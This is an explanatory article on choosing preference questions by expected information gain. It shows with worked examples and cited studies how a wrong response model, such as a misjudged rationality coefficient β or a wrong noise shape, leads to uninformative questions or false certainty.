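# Information-Optimal Preference Questions When the Response Model Is Wrong

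## How does an information-optimal questioner choose, and where does the response model enter?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them. Market researchers and psychologists do it with surveys. Robots, recommendation systems and language models now do it too, often by showing someone two options and recording which one they pick. Few people will answer more than a few dozen such questions, so before each one, many systems estimate how much they would learn from each candidate question and ask the one with the highest estimate. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) choose questions this way for a robot arm learning to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. *VISTA* (2026) applies a variant to the survey questions a language model uses to adapt to a new user.

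The estimate needs an assumption about how people answer, called the response model or, in statistics, the likelihood. It gives the probability of each answer, given what the person wants. If real people answer differently from the model, a system can maximise information perfectly and still ask poor questions or reach confident wrong conclusions.

### From preferences to answers

Suppose a household robot has to clear plates from a table with wine glasses on it. It can move fast and close to the glasses (option A) or slowly and well clear of them (option B), and it asks its owner which they prefer. That is a question, or query. A utility function gives each option a number, higher the more the owner likes it. Much of the work in this area builds the number as a weighted sum of features:

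u(A) = w₁ · speed(A) + w₂ · distance from glasses(A) + …

The robot can compute the features for itself, so in Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, the weights are all it has to learn. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights. After each answer, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) · P(w)

The first factor on the right is the response model. A crude version would give probability 1 to whichever option has the higher utility, but then a single slip (an answer that goes against the person's own preference) would rule out the true weights for good. The usual choice is softer. Under Boltzmann-rational choice, people pick the better option more often the larger its advantage:

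P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

For two options, this is the logistic or Bradley–Terry model. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0 every answer is a coin flip, and the error rate falls toward zero as β grows. When β times the utility difference is 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time; at 2 they do so 88% of the time, and at 4, 98%. *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (2023) describes this model as the one behind most of the active-learning literature. Researchers commonly use one fixed β to represent the overall noisiness of human feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), though *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) includes a version in which each person has their own β.

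Only the product of β and the utility difference enters the formula, so doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. Some papers omit β. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) does so and restricts the weight vector to a length of at most 1, on the grounds that multiplying all the weights by a positive constant leaves the person's ranking of options unchanged. But this scaling does change the predicted error rate. In a model without β, a longer weight vector makes the predicted answers more reliable, as a larger β would, so the cap on length also limits how reliable a person can be on any given question.

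### What a question is worth

To compare questions, the robot needs a measure of uncertainty. Shannon's entropy is the standard one. For a set of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and its unit is the bit. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, a certainty has none, and an 88–12 split comes to about 0.53 bits.

The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the average amount by which the answer should reduce the entropy of the belief about the weights:

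EIG = H(weights) − average over answers of H(weights | answer)

An equivalent form turns the calculation round and measures uncertainty about the answer:

EIG = H(answer) − average over weights of H(answer | weights)

The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the owner will say. The second is the noise that would remain if the robot already knew the owner's preferences. The two forms are always equal because the answer and the weights carry the same amount of information about each other. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, recommended the second form because it is easier to compute. Entropy over many weights is usually intractable, while the entropy of a two-way answer is a one-line formula. The second form also avoids a separate belief update for every candidate question and possible reply. They interpreted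 it as a search for disagreement, in which the best question is one where each plausible set of weights gives a confident prediction but the predictions conflict.

A small example shows how both forms work. A robot considers two equally likely hypotheses. Either the owner is in a hurry and prefers A, or the owner is careful and prefers B. Under each hypothesis, β times the utility difference is 2, so the owner gives the right answer 88% of the time. Before the question, the robot's belief about the owner has 1 bit of entropy. Answer A raises the probability of "in a hurry" to 88%, and answer B does the same for "careful". Both answers leave 0.53 bits, so the gain is about 0.47 bits. The other form gives the same gain from the entropy of the answer. A and B are equally likely, so that entropy is also 1 bit, and 0.53 bits of it would remain as noise even if the robot knew the owner's type.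 The difference is again 0.47 bits.

Under the same model, a question for which β times the difference is 4 would have a gain of 0.87 bits. If that product were 0.2, the owner would be right only 55% of the time and the gain would be below 0.01 bits. A question on which both hypotheses favour the same option by the same margin has zero gain, however reliable the answer.

Subtracting the noise keeps the robot from asking questions its owner can't answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that knows only that its owner's ideal speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second. A question that splits this range in half asks the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. They also proved that even a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal, an older criterion that aims to eliminate as many hypotheses as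 possible. The same question scores zero under EIG. But this protection depends on the accuracy of the noise term, which comes entirely from the response model.

The system scores the candidate questions, asks the highest-scoring one, updates its belief on the answer and repeats, using the posterior as its new prior. In the example, if the owner answers A, asking the same question again scores only 0.21 bits, because the robot already leans one way. A second A would raise its confidence to 98%, while a B would return it to even odds. Real systems have too many possible weights to list, so they draw a sample of weight vectors from the current belief and average over those.

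The loop looks only one step ahead because planning a whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. Bıyık and colleagues show that, with a finite set of questions and no sampling error, the one-step method still comes within a fraction ε of the best sequence's information if it may ask log(1/ε) times as many questions. The information in that guarantee is again calculated from the response model, as it is in the rules for stopping. Bıyık and colleagues stop when no question's expected information exceeds the penalty for asking it, and *VISTA* stops when the best remaining score falls below a set fraction of the user's initial maximum.

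### Where the response model enters

The robot in the example used the 88% figure three times. It first used it to predict the owner's answer, averaging 88% under one hypothesis and 12% under the other to get even odds of hearing A. It then used it to calculate the posterior that each possible answer would produce. After the owner replied, it used the figure again to decide how far to update its belief.

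Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, identify two uses of the response model, one in designing the experiment and one in drawing inferences from it. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, identify two uses within the design step itself, in the prediction and in the imagined posterior, and call this a "nested dependence on the likelihood". They attribute EIG's particular fragility when the model is wrong to this nesting.

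Because the same formula serves all three purposes, the robot's own measure of progress can hide the error. Suppose the owner is watching television and answers at random. The robot expects an answer to reduce its entropy from 1 bit to 0.53, and either answer does exactly that, even though the robot has learned nothing. Repeating the question could expose the problem, because under the model a second answer contradicts the first 21% of the time, whereas random answers do so half the time. But someone would have to compare the answers with the predictions, and the basic loop has no such step.

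### A wrong model and a poor prior

A response model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches how the person actually answers. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, write this as f(x) ≠ m(x, θ) for all θ, where f is the real distribution of answers to question x and m is the model's distribution with parameters θ. Whether a model is misspecified therefore depends on which parameters the system may adjust. When a person behaves like a Boltzmann chooser with a β of 3, the model can be misspecified if the system fixes β at 1, but it is not if the system learns β along with the weights.

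A poor prior is a different fault, in which the response model is right but the system starts out believing the wrong thing. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), who use a language model to supply better starting beliefs about a new user in *Agentic-Priors*, describe the effects as poor early recommendations and slower learning. In the two-hypothesis example, suppose the robot begins 95% sure of the wrong hypothesis. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by about 7.4, and each wrong answer divides them by the same amount, so with 88% right answers the robot needs about two questions, on average, to return to even odds. In this case, the answers will eventually outweigh any prior that gives the truth some probability. There is no such guarantee with a misspecified model, because none of its possible settings is true and the best-fitting one can depend on which questions the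 system asks.

The delay can still hurt performance. Merker and colleagues simulated people who had taught a robot by demonstration while neglecting one or two features of the task, and who then answered its questions just as its response model assumed. A robot that discarded what it had inferred about the neglected features, and concentrated its belief about irrelevant features near zero, did 13.0% better after five questions than one that kept its original belief, and 11.3% better after ten. The original belief was a poor prior because of an earlier error in the response model, which had treated the demonstrations as if the teacher had attended to every feature.

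*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) lists omitted variables, mistaken beliefs about the structure of the errors and overly simple model classes as common causes of misspecification in statistics generally. For preference questions, it is useful to distinguish four kinds of misspecification.

The mildest error in the response model is a wrong noise level. Someone choosing between restaurants while minding two children makes more mistakes than the model's fixed β allows for, though still fewer when the choice is clearer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports simulations in which a system that estimated β from data learned significantly better than one that assumed β = 1. Simulated people are also often very reliable. For example, *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*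 (2024) tuned β until about 95% of answers agreed with the true preferences.

The model can also get the shape of the noise wrong, and then no value of β will fix it. For example, a shopper might tap the wrong button one time in twenty, whether the choice is obvious or close. Under the Boltzmann model, mistakes on obvious choices almost never happen.

A third possibility is that the utility function has the wrong form or lacks a feature. Suppose a flat-hunter turns down a cheap, central flat because it is above a nightclub. If the system has features for rent and commuting time but none for noise, it infers that the flat-hunter does not mind a long commute. The model can also contain a feature that the person overlooks. Merker and colleagues allow for this by giving every feature its own β on every question, which is zero if the person ignores that feature.

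Finally, preferences may shift during the questioning. A couple comparing holidays may discover around the eighth pair that they care about quiet much more than they thought, so their early and late answers reflect different weights. Arcanjo and colleagues explicitly state the usual assumption that a user's coefficients are the same in every task. Boltzmann choice also assumes considerable self-knowledge. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational chooser would have to know exactly how valuable each option is, and that people who are still finding out what they like don't know this.

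### An old criterion with an old warning

Lindley introduced EIG in 1956, building on Shannon's work to measure the information an experiment provides when the aim is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, connected it to decision-making by showing that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility under a reasonable constraint on the utility function. Abdulsamad and colleagues add that this justification applies only if the data come from the assumed likelihood at some setting of its parameters.

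The criteria were largely impractical to compute for decades, according to Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk's (2024) survey, *Optimal experimental design*. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay (1992) derived three such criteria for choosing a learning system's data and warned in the abstract that all of them assume a correct hypothesis space, which "may prove to be their main weakness". Thirty years later, Sloman and colleagues found that researchers still usually justified active learning by assuming that the model was correct.

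## How does a wrong noise model lead to uninformative questions?

### If people never made mistakes

Suppose the robot assumes that its owner never makes a mistake, so β is infinite. Each set of weights then determines the answer, and the noise term in the EIG is zero. The EIG therefore equals the entropy of the answer, which depends on how the question splits the hypotheses. If half the probability lies on weights that favour each option, the EIG is one bit, the maximum for a question with two possible answers.

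Under an error-free model, the size of the preference does not affect a question's score. For the owner whose ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 scores 1 bit. The choice between 2.5 and 7.5 also splits the range in half and scores 1 bit, so the criterion does not favour it, even though most owners could make that choice at once.

Market researchers built questionnaires on this assumption. In conjoint analysis, they estimate how much a customer values each feature of a product from the customer's choices between whole products. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, treated each choice as a hard constraint on those values. Each new question was meant to split the region of values that fit all earlier answers into equal parts. They called this choice balance and noted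 that equal parts maximise entropy. Among balanced questions, they preferred those that cut across the region's longest axis, where the uncertainty is greatest. Balance was a popular goal at the time, and Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, list eight papers by other researchers that kept it as one criterion for choosing questions.

The error-free method did well in simulations where customers felt strongly about the features and so answered accurately. In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) found that it was more accurate than random questions and two established designs when people made few errors, but not when they made many. They thought this was probably because a single wrong answer does permanent damage under a model that assumes no errors.

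### A close call against a clear choice

Most current systems allow for some errors, but they can still assume too few. Suppose the robot can ask one of two questions. On question A, the hypotheses are split 50/50 over which option is better, and the better option has only 0.3 more units of utility. On question B, they are split 15/85, but the better option has 3 more units under every hypothesis. The robot assumes a β of 10, while its owner's true β is 1.

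| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Split of the hypotheses | 50/50 | 15/85 |
| Utility difference | 0.3 | 3 |
| Right answers if β = 10 | 95% | almost 100% |
| Information gain if β = 10 | 0.72 bits | 0.61 bits |
| Right answers if β = 1 | 57% | 95% |
| Information gain if β = 1 | 0.016 bits | 0.41 bits |

The robot asks A because it expects 0.72 bits from A and 0.61 from B. An observer who knew the owner's true β and updated correctly would gain only 0.016 bits from the answer to A, and about 26 times as much from the answer to B.

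The wrong β does more damage once the owner has answered. The robot becomes 95% sure of whichever hypothesis the answer favours, but it is right 57% of the time. Scored by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth, its belief is on average 0.91 bits worse than if it had not asked. Asking B would not fully solve this. With a β of 10, an answer to B multiplies the odds by e³⁰, about ten trillion, so the robot becomes practically certain of something false whenever the owner answers wrongly, which happens on about 5% of such questions. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) describes a similar danger with real users, in which a system settles too early on the wrong type of user.

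Many errors in β don't change which question the robot asks. In this example, the robot chooses A over B only when it assumes a β above about 8.3. If it assumed 5, it would overstate its owner's reliability fivefold but still ask B, the better question.

It helps to think of β as setting an exchange rate between an even split and a wide gap. When β is very high, the score depends almost entirely on the split. When β is very low, the EIG is approximately

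β² · V / (8 ln 2)

where V is the variance of the utility difference across the hypotheses. V is 0.09 for question A and 4.59 for question B, so a sufficiently low β makes B look about 50 times as valuable, despite its lopsided split. Setting β too high therefore pushes the robot toward even splits, however narrow the gap.

The same thing can happen with individual features. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, and the criterion then picks pairs of movements that differ in the features the robot still needs to learn about. If the person overlooks one of those features, they will answer at random when a pair differs only in that feature, even though the robot scored the pair as informative.

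### When the assumed β is too low

If the owner is instead careful, with a β of 10, and the robot assumes 1, the robot asks B and could gain 0.61 bits, when A would have offered 0.72. That is a loss of 16%, compared with 96% for the opposite mistake. The robot also updates too cautiously. An answer to B multiplies its odds by about 20 instead of ten trillion, so it may ask more questions about something the owner has already settled.

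*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* gives a more general argument that underestimating β is safer than overestimating it. If a person never errs, the true preferences remain among the best-fitting ones whatever β the system assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true preferences falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The simulations showed the same asymmetry, and the paper recommends erring on the low side when no accurate estimate is available. But the robot in those simulations chose its questions at random, so they tested only how a wrong β affects updating.

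Assuming a low β can lead to uninformative questions when the system also uses β to choose what to ask. Suppose question B were more lopsided, with 99% of the probability on one side. With an assumed β of 1, B's expected information would be 0.038 bits, still more than A's 0.016, so the robot would choose B. For the careful owner, B would actually yield 0.08 bits and A would yield 0.72. The robot would lose 89% of the available information by asking a question it could already have answered with 99% confidence.

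The same paper also tested separately how β affects choosing a question and interpreting the answer. A simulated robot could ask a person to compare two movements, to demonstrate one, or to stop the robot at a chosen point. The simulated people were reliable at comparisons (β = 10), poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and in between at stopping the robot (β = 1). The four versions of the test covered every combination of using the correct values or a default of 1 for each task. The correct values were particularly important for choosing the question, because the default understated how reliable the comparisons were. In another setting, the default overstated the reliability of every kind of feedback, and the β used for interpretation had a significant effect. So the advice to err on the low side is good for interpreting answers, but it isn't safe to apply it to choosing questions.

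Even when people answer every kind of question equally reliably, the best kind to ask depends on β. The paper found that demonstrations were more informative when β was high and comparisons when it was low. Its explanation is that a very noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from all possible movements, most of which reveal little, while a comparison can leave those movements out.

A less reliable person can also be more informative. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who never errs reveals which option is better but never by how much. If someone sometimes confuses options of similar value, how often they err reveals the size of the gap. Suppose the robot knows that its owner prefers the slow movement, but considers it equally likely that the difference is 0.3 or 3. If β is infinite, the answer is the same either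 way, so the question yields no information. It yields 0.02 bits at a β of 10 and 0.16 at a β of 1. In the paper's experiments with several teachers whose β values the system already knew, it was often better to ask a less rational one. A system that sets β too high will undervalue questions that could reveal the size of a gap.

Approximations can cause a related loss. Biyik and colleagues use the logistic model to choose questions, but they replace it with a simpler formula to speed up the sampling of weights. This formula gives a likelihood of 1 to every set of weights that agrees with the answer. If the owner picks the slow movement, as expected, the formula gives the same likelihood to a gap of 0.3 and a gap of 3, and it would distinguish them only if the owner picked the other movement by mistake.

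### Noise of a different shape

In all of these examples, people follow the Boltzmann model and only the robot's β is wrong. The robot's model can also be wrong about which questions are hard.

The simplest alternative is a constant slip rate, as when a shopper taps the wrong button on one choice in twenty, whether the choice is close or obvious. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia used it to repair the error-free method. They assumed that every customer picks the best product with the same probability on every question, and estimated that probability from a pretest. They then tested the method on simulated customers with logistic noise, deliberately making the assumption somewhat wrong. Accounting for errors and adding better priors helped where the old method had been weak, and the predictions changed little over a wide range of slip rates.

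The repair softened the updates, but the system still searched for balanced questions. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) shows why a constant slip rate cannot stop a system from choosing close calls. If the noise depends only on which option is truly better, the EIG depends only on the noise and on how the question splits the hypotheses. With two options and the same slip rate for both, the noise term is the same for every question, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. At a slip rate of 5%, question A is worth 0.71 bits and question B 0.40, and A ranks higher at any rate below 50%. The paper also shows that, under this kind of noise, always asking the question with the highest EIG is the best policy for reducing entropy over any number of questions. This guarantee is stronger than the one for Boltzmann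 choice, but it holds only if close calls are as easy as clear choices.

If people do make mistakes at a constant rate, the logistic model can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer 5% of the time on every question, and the robot assumes Boltzmann choice with a β of 1. The robot expects 0.41 bits from B and asks it, and the answer is worth 0.40. Question A would have been worth 0.71 bits, but the robot has no reason to discover this, because the two models differ about A and nearly agree about B, the only question it asked.

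Some systems combine the two shapes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a 2017 model by Christiano and colleagues in which people follow Boltzmann choice 90% of the time and otherwise answer at random. In this model, close calls are still harder than clear choices, but people are right at most 95% of the time. When two hypotheses predict opposite answers, a single answer can therefore multiply the odds between them by at most 19. This limit would keep the robot in our example from becoming falsely certain after a mistake on B.

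Normal noise is much closer to logistic noise. It adds a random error from a bell curve to the utility difference, and with suitable scaling it almost matches the logistic curve, except that mistakes on clear choices are even rarer. Switching between the two can still reverse a ranking. If we change question B's split to 21/79 and keep β at 10, B is worth 0.74 bits under either kind of noise. Question A is worth 0.72 bits with logistic noise and 0.76 with matching normal noise, so the robot would ask B if it assumed logistic noise and A if it assumed normal noise. But the wrong question yields only about 0.02 bits less information than the right one.

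*Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result from a larger simulation. The researchers placed 10,000 foods on a map, with similar foods close together, and represented a person's taste as a point on it. People prefer whichever of two foods is nearer to their point. The simulated answers had normal noise, while the system assumed logistic noise. Every method did worse than with a correct model, but after up to 80 questions, choosing questions to maximise information still located people's tastes more accurately than choosing them at random.

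That test also included a model that was wrong about which pairs are hard to compare. Canal and colleagues considered three ways reliability might depend on the distance between two foods. With a constant noise setting, comparisons become easier as the foods get further apart, provided the person's point stays the same distance from the boundary between them. A normalised setting removes this effect. With a decaying setting, reliability rises at first and then falls, so very different foods, such as a soup and a cake, are hard to compare. Information gain kept its lead even in a simulation where the system assumed the decaying setting but the answers followed the normalised one. However, the researchers had fitted the overall noise level to nearly a million real judgements of which foods are similar. The result is therefore good evidence that a system can tolerate a somewhat wrong shape when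 the overall noise level is about right, but it is little evidence about what happens when β is wrong by a factor of ten.

Another way to depend less on the noise model's shape is to let people say they can't decide. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) tests a method that learns from two kinds of indecisive answer as well as ordinary choices. Allowing for a more general family of noise models had essentially no effect on how fast this method learned, but it slowed the two alternatives further. An "I can't decide" identifies a close call directly, while forced choices reveal one only through inconsistent answers.

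### Does information gain keep questions easy?

The noise term does give EIG an advantage over asking the question whose answer is least predictable. If the robot correctly assumes a β of 1, the answer to question A has an entropy of 1 bit and the answer to question B has 0.69, so a rule based on unpredictability alone would ask A. EIG also subtracts the noise, which is 0.98 bits for A and 0.28 for B. That leaves about 0.02 bits for A and 0.41 for B, so EIG selects B.

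Bıyık and colleagues concluded from this property that a robot that maximises information will ask questions that people can answer. They tested the claim with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, and with 12 people on a real robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they were also less likely to say that the options looked the same, and they preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from information gain.

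Bıyık and colleagues adopted information gain in 2024 because of the study's results. But the study compared information gain with volume removal, which is known to favour indistinguishable options. The participants did not answer random questions, and the researchers did not vary the assumed β. In the accompanying simulations, information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. Bıyık and colleagues say that the method is limited by the accuracy of its model of the human.

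In the speed example, the protection can disappear if the robot assumes a high β. Suppose the owner's utility falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the ideal speed. With a β of 1, the easy choice between 2.5 and 7.5 has an EIG of about 0.74 bits and the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 has only 0.007, so a robot that maximizes EIG would ask the easy question. With an assumed β of 100, both questions have an EIG of 0.998 bits. Real systems estimate EIG from a limited sample of weights, so they could end up picking between the two by chance.

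In that example, the robot has an easy question that also splits the hypotheses evenly. Such questions are common at the start, when the hypotheses still differ in major ways. Later, the remaining hypotheses are similar, and a question that splits them evenly is likely to involve two options of nearly equal value, which makes it hard to answer. The robot then has to weigh an even split against an easier question, as in the choice between A and B, and its decision depends on β. In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, information gain reduced wrong answers mainly in the early questions.

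## Do people err more on optimised questions, and can their noise be learned?

So far, each person has had a single β for every question, whether or not the robot knew its value. Under that model, people make more mistakes when the options are close in utility, so extra mistakes on optimised questions would not prove the model wrong. The model is wrong if β changes with the question, so that people make more mistakes on one pair than on another with the same utility difference. If β is lower on the questions expected to give the most information, a robot that learned β from ordinary questions will overestimate how much it can learn from the optimised ones.

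### Less consistent answers to more efficient questions

Much of the evidence comes from discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose between products or policies that differ on a few attributes. Researchers rate a set of questions by its statistical efficiency, meaning how small the standard errors of the estimated weights are expected to be. Like EIG, this rating depends on an assumed response model. *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) reports 44 experiments in two product categories, which varied the number of attributes and the differences between their levels. People answered less consistently as efficiency rose, whatever the number of attributes. The effect remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences in people's preferences.

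Choice modellers usually describe noise by the size of a random error in the utilities, and β is the inverse of that size. The field review *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments* (Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2008 result as a larger error variance in more efficient designs, which means a lower β. A single β fitted to a mixture of questions would then be too high for the efficient ones.

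One reason may be that efficient questions often make people weigh many things at once. Under the logistic model with β set to 1, an answer contributes

p(1 − p) · x²

to the information about a feature's weight, where p is the predicted probability of choosing the first option and x is the difference between the options on that feature. Some designers start by assuming that all the weights are zero. Then p is ½ for every question, no question looks harder than another, and the efficient choice is to make the options differ as much as possible. Street and Burgess designs, a widely used family, rest on this assumption. Ribeiro and colleagues note that in such designs nearly every attribute tends to vary within a question.

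Suppose each of a person's weights varies independently from one answer to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and on average they prefer one option by 1 unit of utility. If the options differ by one unit on a single attribute, the utility difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the person goes against their average preference about 2% of the time. If the options differ by one unit on each of four attributes, the standard deviation is 1 and the person does so 16% of the time, so no single β fits both questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) calls this preference noise and distinguishes it from response noise, which depends on how close the utilities are. In the paper's simulations, Bayesian active learning stayed more efficient than random questions under response noise, but under preference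 noise it did so only when the noise was small.

Ribeiro and colleagues also review a 2005 study in which Viney, Savage and Louviere compared three health-care designs, including a random one and one made of balanced pairs, between which people should be indifferent. The estimated weights were much the same, but answers to the balanced pairs were more variable. A constant β would predict some of that extra variability. In a 2011 study, also in the review, Bliemer and Rose found that efficient designs still gave smaller standard errors than a traditional design, so any noise the efficient questions added did not cancel their advantage.

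In all this work, researchers compared designs by their efficiency over a whole survey. An EIG questioner uses each answer to choose the next question, and it subtracts the expected noise, which a design built on zero weights can't do. The 2008 result is therefore a good reason to suspect that β is lower on informative questions, but it doesn't show how much lower β is on the questions EIG would choose.

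### Does the design change how people answer?

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran their own test, on surveys about carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizzas. The first two surveys had 32 designs each and the others 33. The researchers randomly assigned about 50 members of an Australian web panel to each design. They checked each participant's answers for what they call perfect separation, which means that some set of weights can reproduce all of the answers.

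The design alone affects how often answers pass the test. With four products and four paired choices, 8 of the 16 possible answer patterns pass, but with all six pairs, only 8 of 64 do. The researchers therefore generated 1,000 random sets of answers for every design and used the share that passed as a baseline.

Without the baseline, Street and Burgess designs produced significantly fewer perfectly consistent people in the carbon and solar surveys, and significantly more in the flight and pizza surveys. With the baseline, none of these four effects was significant at the 5% level, though the p-values ran from 0.051 to 0.105. The only design effect that remained significant was for designs made with the SAS statistics package in the pizza survey. Even with the baseline, people in the carbon and solar surveys were more often perfectly consistent when the options in a question differed on more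 attributes. There was no clear effect of this kind in the other two surveys.

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that a design can influence how people respond. The evidence for an effect of design type is weak, and the effect of larger differences seems at first to contradict the 2008 finding. Their explanation is that some questions make it easier to use a simple rule, such as always taking the cheapest option. A person who does this looks very reliable, so a robot would infer a high β and a very large weight on price, when the person may only have been saving effort.

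The test can't distinguish a simple rule from low noise, since both produce perfectly consistent answers. It also gives only a yes or no for each person, and none of the comparisons isolates questions chosen by EIG. Consistency is poor evidence of accuracy, which is the main warning for a robot that learns from a person's answers.

### Asking the same question twenty times

A more direct way to measure noise is to repeat a question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons each over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. The researchers shuffled the positions of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to notice.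 They analysed responses from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

Across the two studies, people changed around 10 to 18% of their answers on controversial pairs. In the larger study, people gave their own usual answer 86 to 88% of the time on these pairs and 99.0 to 99.6% of the time on three uncontroversial pairs. To match these rates in the logistic model, β times the utility difference would have to be, very roughly, 1.9 for the controversial pairs and 5 for the uncontroversial ones.

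These figures slightly overstate how stable the participants' answers were, because the researchers counted how often each person gave their own more frequent answer. Someone who flipped a coin on all 20 occasions would still score about 59% on average.

Answers to the controversial pairs varied more when the decision was difficult, as measured by how close the two patients' scores were rather than by self-report. The researchers calculated the scores by fitting weights to each person's answers and scaling the weight vector to length 1. For the controversial pairs, the correlation between the gap in scores and stability was 0.43. Boltzmann choice predicts this pattern, and the correlation is evidence against a constant slip rate as the full explanation.

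People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair, so haste doesn't explain the changes. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain them either. One of the clear pairs differed on all five features, as did all three controversial pairs, and people were 99.0% stable on it. This is some evidence that differences on many attributes aren't enough to make people unreliable, although five features is not many.

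A follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20% of the time. This time, the difficulty of each repeated question was calculated from the person's answers to the other questions, so the repeated answers could not affect it. Answers to close calls were again less stable, as were the answers of people who spread their attention over more features.

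Some of the instability came from changes in the weights. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that two sessions' models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. For the people with the least stable answers and models, one type of predictive model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group. A robot that fitted a single β to everything would treat a change of mind as carelessness. It should discount careless answers, but after a real change of mind it should rely on the later ones.

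The kidney studies used pairs that the researchers had chosen to be clear or controversial for people in general. An EIG questioner selects pairs for which its model is uncertain about one particular person's answer, and late in a session these may be much closer calls than the studies' pairs. The studies also mostly spread their repeats over days, whereas a robot may ask all its questions in ten minutes. The 10 to 18% figure is therefore a useful guide to how noisy a hard question can be, but it isn't an estimate of the error rate on EIG questions.

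An adaptive questioner makes that rate harder to measure because it gives each person a different set of questions. In an article in the *Journal of Choice Modelling*, Louviere et al. warn that individual sets lead researchers to confuse differences between the questions with differences between the people. If one owner seems noisy, the owner may be careless, or the robot may have asked that owner harder questions. Asking everyone a few of the same questions, or asking each person a few questions twice, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

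### Learning β together with the weights

If β varies between people, the robot can learn each person's β by giving it a prior and updating it along with the weights.

But the logistic formula uses only the product of β and the weights, so no amount of data can distinguish weights of 3 and 4 with a β of 1 from weights of 0.6 and 0.8 with a β of 5. The robot has to fix a scale, for instance by requiring the weight vector to have length 1, so that the vector's direction describes the preferences and β describes the reliability. Capping the length, as Merker and colleagues do with a preset β, would not be enough if β were unknown, because the robot could still halve the weights and double β without changing any prediction.

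Once the scale is fixed, the robot learns about β mainly from contradictions. If some set of weights reproduces every answer, the best-fitting β is infinite, because raising β never worsens the fit. The separation test of Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also checks whether one person's answers contain enough contradictions to estimate β without a prior. With few questions, they often don't. With five features and ten questions that don't depend on the answers, some set of weights can reproduce half of all possible answer patterns, so a person who flips a coin every time has a 50% chance of showing no contradictions. After 20 questions, the chance is about 1%.

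Adaptive questions can remove even this safeguard. Suppose the robot always asks a question that divides the weights still consistent with every earlier answer, as the error-free polyhedral method did and as a robot that assumes a very high β nearly does. Some weights then remain consistent whatever the person says, so the answers never contradict one another, and the coin-flipper still looks infallible after a hundred questions. The robot could detect the errors by repeating a question or by asking one whose answer it can already predict. But a robot that maximises information about the weights will rarely do either, because it expects to learn little about them that way.

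### Adding a slip rate

A person with a high β can still press the wrong button. To allow for this, the response model can include a slip rate ε:

P(A over B) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

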